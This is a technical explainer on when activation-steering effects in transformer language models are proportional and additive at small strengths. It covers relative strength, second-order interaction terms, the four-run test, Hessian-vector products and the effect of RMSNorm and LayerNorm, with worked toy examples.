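# Local Linearity of Steering Effects at Small Intervention Strengths

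## Steering vectors, coefficients and what additive means

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. Local linearity means that when these additions are small, the change in output is roughly proportional to their size, and the effects of several additions roughly sum. The approximation fails as the additions grow, and how soon it fails depends on the computations in the layers between the addition and the output.

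### The residual stream and the layers that add to it

Almost all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a long vector of numbers, the activation, at each token position. The residual stream is this vector as it develops through the model. It starts as an embedding, a stored vector for the token, and each layer computes an output from it and adds that output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

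Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and its output is a weighted sum of linear projections of the vectors at those positions. The weights are also computed from these vectors, so a change in the residual stream can alter both what information the layer moves and which positions it comes from.

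A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

In most current models, a normalisation layer rescales the vector before each attention and MLP layer. The common versions divide the vector by a measure of its overall size, such as the standard deviation or root mean square of its entries, and then multiply each entry by a learned factor.

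After the last layer and a final normalisation, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total of these values, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Attention layers use the same function to turn raw scores into weights.

### How researchers make and apply a steering vector

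A steering vector is usually computed as a difference of average activations. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter matches a behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal, and the other matches its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the position of the letter, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Because the two prompts in a pair are otherwise identical, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels.

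Applying the vector takes one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer the activation h becomes

h + a·u

where u is the steering vector and a is its coefficient, also called its strength. A negative coefficient pushes the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas the experiments in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) add it at the last position only. The same u and the same a can thus amount to rather different interventions.

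The added vector is the same for every prompt, but its effect varies because it depends on the activation already present and on everything the model computes afterwards (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on 36 datasets of binary-choice questions, starts from earlier findings that a vector with a positive effect on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Because of this variation, an average over prompts can be misleading when testing whether two effects sum. If the joint effect exceeds the sum by one unit on half the prompts and falls short by one unit on the other half, the average looks perfectly additive.

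### Coefficient and relative strength

A coefficient of 2 means the researcher added twice the steering vector to the activation. The relative size of this disturbance depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the activation, and both vary a great deal.

Activations get longer with depth because each layer adds to them. In *Angular Steering* (2025), their length grows exponentially across layers in every model tested, at rates that differ within model families. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their steering vectors to a common length across behaviours but kept the differences between layers. They then used a constant multiplier to search for the best layer, and acknowledge that this could have skewed the result because different layers may need different magnitudes.

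Relative strength removes much of the problem. It is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation:

relative strength = ‖a·u‖ / ‖h‖

If u has length 40, the coefficient is 2 and the activation has length 400, the relative strength is 0.2. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the added vector's length by the average length of unsteered activations at the layer, and used a value of 0.2 to compare steering at seven depths in four models. This keeps the added vector the same at every token position, so the actual ratio varies around the stated value. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead divides by the length of each activation, so every position receives exactly the same relative strength but the added vector's length varies.

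In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at layers 22 to 24 have average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the steering directions have lengths of 33 to 59. A coefficient of 1 on the raw direction therefore gives a relative strength of roughly one seventh. If the direction were first rescaled to the length of the activation, the same coefficient would add a vector about seven times as long, which the researchers expected to produce degenerate text.

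Raw coefficients have also produced at least one false trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw coefficient, steering seemed to work better in larger models, across a range of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same raw addition ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. Once they used relative strength and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, they found no significant trend, although a moderate one remains within their confidence interval. Correcting only the output measure, or only the choice of layer and strength, also removed the trend, so the units were not the only cause.

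Two vectors of equal relative strength are the same size but can have different effects. Raj compared steering vectors with random directions of the same length. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random directions barely changed it.

### The question, and three claims that sound alike

For a prompt with two possible answers, the difference between the answers' logits measures the model's preference. This difference is the output metric, and the choice of metric affects the results. Suppose the difference is −0.5 without steering. Adding vector u raises it by 1, to 0.5, and adding vector v instead raises it by 2, to 1.5. The effects are additive if adding both vectors raises it by 3, to 2.5.

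Two interventions are additive if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. The interaction term is the joint effect minus that sum. If the separate effects sum to 3, a joint effect of 4 gives an interaction term of +1, and the interventions are superadditive. A joint effect of 2.4 gives −0.6, and they are subadditive.

People describe steering as "linear" when they mean any of three claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

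*Proportionality* means that doubling a single vector's coefficient doubles its effect. Results from Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat suggest how this can fail. They measured the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour over 50 test questions. For coordination with other AI systems, this probability was 0.22 without steering, rose to 0.39 with a multiplier of +1 and fell only to 0.20 with a multiplier of −1. For sycophancy, it fell with both multipliers, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56.

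Some of this nonlinearity comes from measuring in probabilities. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which a single matrix converts the steered activation into logits, so every logit changes in exact proportion to the coefficient, but the probabilities do not. As the coefficient increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, because the softmax gives a growing share of the total to the few tokens whose logits grow fastest. The probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

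*Additivity* means that the joint effect of two vectors equals the sum of their separate effects. It neither guarantees nor follows from proportionality, which means that a single vector's effect scales with its coefficient. Let x and y be the coefficients of u and v, and suppose the effect on the output metric is x + 2y + xy. Each vector's effect is exactly proportional to its coefficient when the other coefficient is zero, but at x = 1 and y = 1 the joint effect is 4, while the separate effects sum to 3. If the effect is instead x² + 2y, the joint effect always equals the sum of the separate ones, but doubling x quadruples the effect of u. Showing that two vectors each have a straight-line response therefore does not show that their effects add. The response along the combined direction u + v must also be straight, and in the formula with the xy term it is not.

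*Combined meaning* is the claim that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts at once, so that adding a vector for French and a vector for formality yields formal French. It is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes as the idea that neural networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks, breaks this idea into two properties: features combine by addition, and the intensity of a feature corresponds to the length of its vector. There are doubts about how far this goes, since a plain sum of vectors for red, blue, square and circle doesn't specify which colour belongs to which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* studies questions of this kind.

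Local linearity concerns only whether steering effects are proportional and additive, not whether the vectors' meanings combine. Additivity means that two vectors' joint effect on an output number equals the sum of their separate effects. Adding a vector for French and one for formality may produce formal French text even if their joint effect on a logit difference is 2.4 rather than the 3 that additivity predicts. Effects can also sum exactly for two vectors that nobody can interpret.

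### A sum of layer outputs that is not a linear function

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". But even though the stream is a sum, it doesn't follow that a vector added at layer 10 is still there at layer 20, or that two vectors added at layer 10 have additive effects.

The premise is right. The vector does remain as a term of the sum. But every layer after the tenth now receives a different input and so produces a different output:

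new activation at layer 20 = old activation at layer 20 + a·u + (changes in the outputs of layers 11 to 20)

The terms in brackets need not be proportional to a, and the terms for u and v need not sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* attributes this to the nonlinear function inside each MLP layer, the normalisation layers, and attention, which brings in information from other positions. It puts most of the emphasis on the MLP and normalisation layers. The essay also argues that writing an activation as a sum of layer outputs guarantees very little by itself. Even in a network with no residual stream, the current activation can be written as a sum over all earlier layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. If such a sum were enough for linearity, every neural network would be linear.

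Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLP layers and left out normalisation, reasoning that it is a fixed linear operation up to a scaling factor. That factor is a problem for steering because it depends on the size of the activation, which steering changes.

After the final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the normalised vector, so the effects of two changes to that vector on any logit difference add exactly. For changes made earlier in the model, how closely the effects add has to be measured. The essay accepts that additive interventions often work approximately, and suggests that residual connections may make approximately additive functions easier for training to find. This conjecture offers a reason why the approximation is often good, but it doesn't bound the error.

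### Derivative, Jacobian and Hessian

A straight line can approximate a nonlinear function near a given point. The derivative is the slope of that line, or the change in output per unit of change in input for a very small change. If a logit difference has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to a coefficient, raising the coefficient by 0.1 raises the difference by about 0.05. The estimate gets worse farther from the point, unless the function is linear.

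An activation has thousands of entries (4,096 in Llama 2 7B Chat). The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of a later activation, or of the output, with respect to an earlier activation. Each row corresponds to one number in the later activation or output, and each column to one number in the earlier activation. Multiplying the Jacobian by a steering vector gives the predicted change in the later activation or output. When the output is a single metric, the Jacobian has one row, called the gradient.

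Predictions from the Jacobian are always proportional and additive, because multiplying a matrix by a sum of two vectors gives the sum of the two products. Interactions can appear only when the slopes change as the activation moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output metric, measures how fast the slopes change. It has one row and one column for each entry of the activation. If the Hessian is zero everywhere, the slopes never change and the metric is linear.

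The two formulas above illustrate the different kinds of entry. For x² + 2y, the slope along x is 2x, which changes as x grows, but the slope along y is 2 whatever x is. The response to u is therefore nonlinear, but the effects of u and v still add. For x + 2y + xy, the slope along y is 2 + x. Adding u at a coefficient of 1 raises the slope along v from 2 to 3, so also adding v at a coefficient of 1 gives a joint effect of 1 + 3 = 4.

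## The first-order approximation and the interaction term

Let the output metric be a function f(h) of the activation h at the steered layer. The prompt and weights are fixed, so f includes everything the model computes after that layer. Adding steering vectors u and v with coefficients a and b changes the metric from f(h) to f(h + a·u + b·v). A Taylor expansion estimates the new value from derivatives at the unsteered activation h, and separates the additive parts of the joint effect from the interaction between u and v.

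### Expanding the output metric

For a change d in the activation, the expansion to second order is

f(h + d) ≈ f(h) + gᵀd + ½·dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian, both at h. The dot product gᵀd is the linear approximation of the change. The dot product of d and Hd, written dᵀHd, measures how the slope along d changes.

With two steering vectors, d is a·u + b·v, and the gradient term splits in two:

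a·gᵀu + b·gᵀv

One part contains only u and its coefficient, and the other only v and its coefficient. The first-order approximation is therefore a sum of two separate effects, whatever the vectors are. The Hessian term splits in three:

½a²·uᵀHu + ½b²·vᵀHv + ab·uᵀHv

The mixed term has no factor of ½ because it arises twice, as uᵀHv and as vᵀHu, and these are equal.

Steering with u alone produces the terms a·gᵀu and ½a²·uᵀHu. Steering with v alone produces b·gᵀv and ½b²·vᵀHv. The joint effect contains all four of these terms. The term in a² bends the response to u, so that doubling a no longer doubles the effect, but the same bend appears in the joint run and cancels in the comparison. The same holds for the term in b². What remains is

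interaction term ≈ ab·uᵀHv

Adding bv changes the gradient by roughly b·Hv, so uᵀHv measures how much v alters the metric's sensitivity to u. If uᵀHv is positive and both coefficients are positive, the vectors are superadditive. Reversing the sign of one coefficient makes them subadditive.

Higher-order terms also matter as the coefficients grow. Terms in a³ and b³ add curvature to the separate responses, while terms in a²b and ab² contribute to the interaction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the error of the second-order expansion. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance between h and h + d, the error is at most L·‖d‖³/6. They estimated L for changes to attention head outputs by probing the Hessian at three points along each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some violations are expected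 because three points can miss the fastest change in the Hessian.

### The four-run test

Measuring the interaction term takes no derivatives. A researcher runs the model four times on the same prompt, with both vectors, with each one alone and with neither, and computes

f(h + a·u + b·v) − f(h + a·u) − f(h + b·v) + f(h)

This equals the interaction term exactly, whatever the coefficients. In the earlier example, the logit difference is −0.5 without steering, 0.5 with u and 1.5 with v. If it is 2.1 with both, the interaction term is 2.1 − 0.5 − 1.5 + (−0.5) = −0.4.

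Using the same four numbers, we can calculate that the effect of v is 1.6 when u is present and 2 when u is absent, and the difference is again 1.6 − 2 = −0.4. An interaction between two steering vectors means that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

One test covers one prompt and one pair of coefficients. Trying four nonzero values for each coefficient takes 25 runs per prompt and gives 16 interaction terms.

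### The interaction as an average of second derivatives

The second-order formula uses the Hessian at a single point, the unsteered activation. An exact formula comes from work on activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from another prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies the component together with its bypass, which is everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point. Switching to another prompt changes the component's output by one vector and the bypass by another. Four runs cover every combination of the old and new values, and the interaction between component and bypass is the same expression as above.

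They prove that this interaction equals the mixed second derivative along the two changes, averaged over a parallelogram. The four corners of the parallelogram are the values of the residual stream in the four runs. The proof needs only two facts: the two changes are vectors added to the same activation, and the rest of the model depends only on their sum. Two steering vectors added at the same layer meet both conditions. Replacing the component's change with a·u and the bypass's change with b·v gives

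interaction term = ab·uᵀH̄v

where H̄ is the average of the Hessian over the parallelogram with corners h, h + a·u, h + b·v and h + a·u + b·v. If the researcher steers at several token positions, h stands for the activations at all of them, joined into one long vector.

The derivation applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. Let s and t run from 0 to 1, and let F(s, t) be the metric at h + s·a·u + t·b·v. The interaction term is then

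[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)] − [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)]

The left bracket is the effect of u with v fully present, and the right bracket is its effect with v absent. Each bracket is the integral of ∂F/∂s from s = 0 to s = 1, so their difference is the integral over s of the change in ∂F/∂s as t goes from 0 to 1. That change is the integral over t of the mixed second derivative, which equals ab·uᵀHv at each point by the chain rule. The difference between the brackets is therefore the average of ab·uᵀHv over the unit square.

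The second-order formula is accurate when the Hessian hardly varies over the parallelogram, because H̄ is then close to H. If the Hessian varies a lot, an estimate from the derivatives at h can get the size of the interaction wrong, and even its sign.

The identity leads to a bound:

|interaction term| ≤ |a|·|b|·‖u‖·‖v‖·(largest ‖H‖ on the parallelogram)

The norm ‖H‖ is the largest absolute second derivative along any unit direction. Halving both coefficients cuts the bound to a quarter or less. The bound covers the worst case, in which both vectors point along the direction of greatest curvature, and most pairs will interact much less than the bound.

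Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two conditions under which the interaction is exactly zero. The first is that either change is zero. The second is that the metric on the parallelogram is a function of s plus a function of t, so that moving along u has the same effect however far the activation has moved along v. A metric that is linear on the parallelogram meets the second condition, but the two functions can also be nonlinear.

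Either condition is enough for a zero interaction, but neither is necessary. For example, if f = xy − xy², where x and y are the two coefficients, neither vector has any effect alone. The joint effect is also zero at x = y = 1, because positive and negative curvature cancel over the parallelogram, but it is ¼ at x = 1 and y = ½. A zero interaction at one pair of coefficients therefore doesn't rule out an interaction at smaller ones.

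The identity requires f to have continuous second derivatives. Softmax and the usual normalisation layers qualify, as do GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that most current MLP layers use. Older networks often use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a corner there. As Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the linear approximation is exact for ReLU layers as long as no input crosses a corner. A crossing can produce an interaction that no derivative at h would predict. If f is ReLU applied to x + y − 1, then x = 0.75 and y = 0.75 each do nothing alone but together give 0.5, even though the Hessian at the starting point is zero. The four-run test still works because it uses only the values of f.

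Venkatesh and Kurapath also say that the error of the linear approximation is proportional to the square of the coefficient and negligible in practice at small strengths. The quadratic scaling follows from the expansion. Their sweep over coefficients is weaker evidence that the error is negligible, because it compares classifier scores for a steering vector with and without a random orthogonal vector added, not a linear prediction with the measured effect.

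### Two toy functions

Let a and b be the coefficients of two vectors, and let the effect on the metric be

f = 2a + b − 0.5ab

The response to each vector alone is exactly linear, and uᵀHv is −0.5. When both coefficients equal α, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects by 0.5α², to second order.

| a = b | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
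| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.295 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 33% |

When a = b, the separate effects grow in proportion to the coefficient and the interaction grows with its square, so the interaction becomes larger relative to the separate effects as the coefficient increases. In this example, the joint effect falls short of the sum of the separate effects by a fraction equal to the coefficient divided by six. The joint effect peaks at 4.5 when a = b = 3 and falls to zero when a = b = 6, although each vector alone still has a large positive effect at that strength.

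The function f = a² + b² is additive but not linear, like the earlier x² + 2y. Starting from a = b = 0, changing either variable alone to 2 raises f by 4, and changing both raises it by 8. But both slopes are zero at the starting point, so the first-order approximation predicts no effect. A successful additivity test therefore doesn't show that a Jacobian would have predicted the effects.

### What "small" means

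The expansion doesn't say which coefficients are small. That requires a tolerance, such as 10%. The additive range of two steering vectors is the set of coefficients at which the interaction term stays below the chosen share of the first-order effect. If both coefficients equal c, the second-order formula puts the limit at

c = tolerance × |gᵀu + gᵀv| / |uᵀHv|

For 2a + b − 0.5ab, the fraction is 3/0.5 = 6, so the additive range ends at 0.6 for a 10% tolerance and at 0.06 for 1%. Zhang and Wang use a similar ratio of curvature to slope, for a single change, as a reliability score for attribution patching.

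The definition breaks down when the two vectors push the metric in opposite directions. For f = 2a − 2b − 0.5ab, the first-order effects cancel at equal coefficients, so the additive range is empty, though the interaction is as large as before. In such cases it makes more sense to compare the interaction with the sum of the absolute values of the two separate effects.

Slope and curvature both depend on the direction of the steering vectors. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured curvature for steering in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the Hessian of the negative log-probability of a target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and averaged it over 12 prompts. In each of 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the largest estimated curvature along any direction was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.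 For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 372 at layer 14 and 3,727 at layer 16. These figures are rough because they come from a 40-step approximation to a matrix with thousands of rows, but they make it implausible that steering stays approximately linear up to the same strength in every direction.

Nearly identical steering vectors can have different upper bounds on their curvature. Azizi and colleagues removed from each steering vector its component along the 15 directions of greatest curvature. That component typically held 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the vector's direction and length hardly changed, but the upper bound on the curvature along it fell by a factor of 1.7 to 12. This doesn't necessarily lengthen the additive range, because the range depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, and removing the high-curvature directions may also reduce the slope.

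The metric matters because the Hessian has two sources. Azizi and colleagues split it into

H = JᵀSJ + (curvature of the layers after the steering)

where J is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the logits, and S is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the logits. For a log-probability, S comes from the softmax, and they argue that JᵀSJ usually dominates. For a logit difference, S is zero and the whole first term disappears. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where the logits are linear in the coefficient, the additive range for any logit difference is unlimited. The coefficient at which a token's probability peaks, by contrast, differs from prompt to prompt. At the peak the slope is zero, so a straight line drawn from the unsteered model has already failed by then.

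In real models, measuring logits instead of log-probabilities removes only part of the curvature. For MLP neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the first-order estimate was off by 41% for a log-probability and 33% for a raw logit.

Layer depth also matters, but its effect varies between models. In GPT-2, the estimated constant L, which limits how fast the Hessian changes, fell from a median of 0.065 at the first layer to 0.0001 at the last. A change to a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear functions before reaching the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the constant did not decline with depth. A coefficient that is small enough at a late layer of one model may therefore be too large at an early layer or in another model.

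### Orthogonal vectors can interact

Two steering vectors u and v can interact even if they are orthogonal (uᵀv = 0). Their interaction depends on uᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, and this can be nonzero for orthogonal vectors. For example, suppose the metric is the product of the first two entries of the activation, both of which are zero before steering. If u adds 1 to the first entry and v adds 1 to the second, the vectors are orthogonal and neither has any effect alone, but together they raise the metric from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report attention heads in GPT-2 that behave similarly, with almost no effect until other parts of the model supply the right input.

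Conversely, two steering vectors can overlap without interacting. Suppose the metric is the square of the activation's first entry. A vector that changes only the second entry doesn't interact with one that changes both, even though the angle between them may be 45 degrees.

If two steering vectors u and v are orthogonal and u is an eigenvector of the Hessian H, their second-order interaction is zero, because Hu is a multiple of u and so vᵀHu = 0. This holds only for the Hessian at that point and for that prompt. Two orthogonal eigenvectors of a Hessian averaged over 12 prompts can still interact on each prompt, with positive and negative interactions that cancel in the average.

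### Vectors added at different layers

Suppose u goes in at layer 10 and v at layer 20. By layer 20 the change a·u has become a different change, Δ, which includes the altered outputs of the layers in between, at every token position they affect. The vector v therefore meets an activation that u has already moved. The four runs still form a parallelogram, now at layer 20 with sides Δ and b·v, and the identity holds with the Hessian of the metric at layer 20. For small coefficients, Δ is about a·Ju, where J is the Jacobian from layer 10 to layer 20, and so

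interaction term ≈ ab·(Ju)ᵀH₂₀v

Layers 11 to 20 affect the interaction only through Δ, because v has not yet been added when they run. The result depends on the direction of u after those ten layers, so the angle between the original u and v is a poor predictor of the result.

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) works through a minimal example of an interaction term. A model copies a number x into two later values and multiplies them, so its output is x². One intervention adds δ₁ to x before the copying, and the other adds δ₂ to one of the copies. Separately, they change the output by 2xδ₁ + δ₁² and xδ₂. Together, they change it by the sum of these plus the interaction term δ₁δ₂. With x = 3 and δ₁ = δ₂ = 1, the separate effects are 7 and 3, and the joint effect is 11.

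A first-order estimate at the unsteered state leaves out the extra 1. Recomputing the slope after adding δ₂ includes it, since the slope with respect to x rises from 6 to 7. The new estimate of 7 is still below the true effect of δ₁ in that state, 8, because it omits δ₁². Ernst and colleagues repeatedly recompute slopes in this way to choose sets of neurons and their strengths.

They also changed pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2 3B on a translation task, and report that the logit of the correct word was highest when the two strengths were unequal. They interpret this as an interaction, but two perfectly additive neurons would give the same pattern if their separate responses peaked at different strengths. The four-run test on the same grid of strengths would distinguish these explanations.

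### Computing uᵀHv

The Hessian of an activation with 4,096 entries has almost 17 million entries, but uᵀHv doesn't require the full matrix. A Hessian-vector product computes Hv directly. The procedure used by Zhang and Wang has three steps:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient g by a backward pass, keeping the record of the computation so that g can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of g with v, which is a single number, and compute its gradient with respect to the activation by a second backward pass. The result is Hv.
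3. Take the dot product of Hv with u.

Differentiating twice took 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for the first-order estimate alone. Azizi and colleagues avoid the second differentiation by computing the gradient after a small step along v and after an equal step in the opposite direction, then dividing the difference by the distance between the two points.

Once Hv is computed, its dot product with any other vector at the same layer gives that vector's predicted interaction with v, with no further model runs. For 20 steering vectors, 20 Hessian-vector products cover all 190 pairs, whereas the four-run test needs a joint run for each pair.

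The derivative method also avoids losing small interactions to rounding. At a = b = 0.1 in the first toy function, the interaction is only 0.005. Half-precision (16-bit) numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can erase the interaction when the logits are in this range. At larger coefficients the four-run test is safer, because Hv describes the model only near h. On one task with Pythia-410M, adding the second-order term to a first-order estimate raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the changes were too large for the expansion to be accurate.

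Three or more steering vectors can interact even when no two of them do. For example, if the metric is xyz, where x, y and z are the vectors' coefficients, any two vectors have a joint effect of zero when the third coefficient is zero, but all three at coefficient 1 have an effect of 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of patching several components equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more. The same counting applies to steering vectors, so five vectors have 10 terms for pairs and 16 for larger groups. The terms for larger groups appear only at third order or higher in the expansion, so they shrink faster than the pairwise terms as the coefficients decrease.

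## Normalisation layers and very large coefficients

In most current models, normalisation is the first nonlinear operation applied after a steering vector is added, because it divides the activation by a measure of its size, which steering changes. This nonlinearity is small when the steering vector is short relative to the activation and dominates when it is long.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, converts an activation h with n entries into

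LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√n

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm, in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They suspected that LayerNorm helps training because its output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, and that subtracting the mean contributes little. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64%. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

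In LayerNorm, only the division by the standard deviation is nonlinear. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the mean subtraction, gain and bias can be merged into the neighbouring layers, but the model must compute the divisor separately for each activation.

Most models normalise the inputs of their attention and MLP layers but not the outputs. OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 normalise the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, as *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes. Neither arrangement rescales the residual stream between layers.

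### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Tripling an activation also triples its root mean square, so the output of RMSNorm stays the same. The output depends only on the activation's direction, and before the gain it always has length √n. The gain then stretches the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves this for both versions.

Leaving out the gain, the Jacobian is

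J = (√n/‖h‖) · (I − ĥĥᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and ĥ = h/‖h‖ is the activation rescaled to length 1. It follows from the quotient rule. A small change d in the activation changes its length by ĥᵀd, so h/‖h‖ changes by d/‖h‖ − ĥ(ĥᵀd)/‖h‖.

The factor √n/‖h‖ makes the response to a given vector smaller when the activation has a larger norm, so relative strength is a more natural unit than the raw coefficient. The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of the change that lies along the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. As *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes, LayerNorm has the same Jacobian with respect to the mean-subtracted activation, so adding the same number to every entry also has no effect on its output.

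A steering vector therefore acts on the next layer mainly by rotating the activation. If it is orthogonal to the activation, a relative strength of 0.1 rotates the activation by 5.7 degrees, 0.2 by 11.3 degrees and 1 by 45 degrees. The same vector can rotate the activations at different tokens by very different amounts. Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 models the activation at the first token is typically close to ten times as long as those at other positions, so a fixed steering vector barely rotates it.

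Lei (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, bounds the error of this linear approximation. If the change is at most a fraction η of the activation's length, the error is at most 3η²/(1 − η)² of the output's length, regardless of how many entries the activation has. At η = 0.1 the bound is 3.7%, but direct calculation for a change orthogonal to the activation gives an error of only 0.5%.

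### Two vectors share a fixed length

Take an activation of length 10 and two directions u and v of length 1, orthogonal to the activation and to each other. Add the same coefficient c along u alone, or along both, and normalise the result to length 1. The output metric is the component of the result along u, which is

c/√(100 + c²) for u alone, and c/√(100 + 2c²) for u and v together.

| Coefficient c | Linear prediction | u alone | u and v together | Shortfall |
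|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.0990 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.408 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.577 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.705 | 29% |

Adding v alone has no effect on this metric, so the two middle columns would be equal if the effects were additive. They are nearly equal at a coefficient of 1. At 10, the two vectors contribute to an output of fixed length, and each contributes less than it would alone. The interventions are subadditive, with a shortfall of about 2% at a relative strength of 0.2, which Raj used, and 10% at about 0.55.

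The second-order formula from the previous section predicts no interaction here at all. Differentiating the Jacobian once more, for normalisation to length 1, gives the mixed second derivative along any two vectors:

−(1/‖h‖²) · [(ĥᵀv)·u⊥ + (ĥᵀu)·v⊥ + (u⊥ᵀv⊥)·ĥ]

where u⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of u and v orthogonal to the activation. All three terms vanish when u, v and h are mutually orthogonal. The shortfall in the table comes from a third-order term, −c³/(2‖h‖³), which equals −0.0005 at a coefficient of 1.

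Interactions appear at much smaller coefficients when one vector is parallel to the activation. Suppose v points in the same direction as h. Adding it at a coefficient of 1 lengthens the activation from 10 to 11 and has no effect alone, because normalisation removes the extra length. But it reduces the effect of u by 9%, from 0.0995 to 0.0905. With a coefficient of −1, the activation shrinks to 9 and the effect of u rises to 0.1104, which is superadditive. Normalisation produces subadditivity in the symmetric example, but in general the sign of the interaction depends on whether the second vector lengthens or shortens the activation.

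### Turning and lengthening in experiments

In most models, normalisation removes length from each layer's input, but length can still matter to the whole model. Each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same output changes the direction of a longer stream less.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the effects of activation direction and length separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from activations. Classifiers trained on activations rescaled to length 1 performed almost as well as those trained on the original activations, while classifiers given only the length performed near chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

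They then steered each model at three quarters of its depth, setting the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the steering direction to values from 0.1 to 0.7. They kept the direction of the steered activation fixed and multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the steered behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all four multipliers.

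This supports the view that the angle determines the intended effect, but length clearly matters for fluency at high strengths. At small strengths, addition hardly changes the length. If an activation is orthogonal to the steering direction, adding a vector at a relative strength of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.1 with that direction and lengthens the activation by 0.5%. Reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes a relative strength of 0.98 and makes the activation 1.4 times as long.

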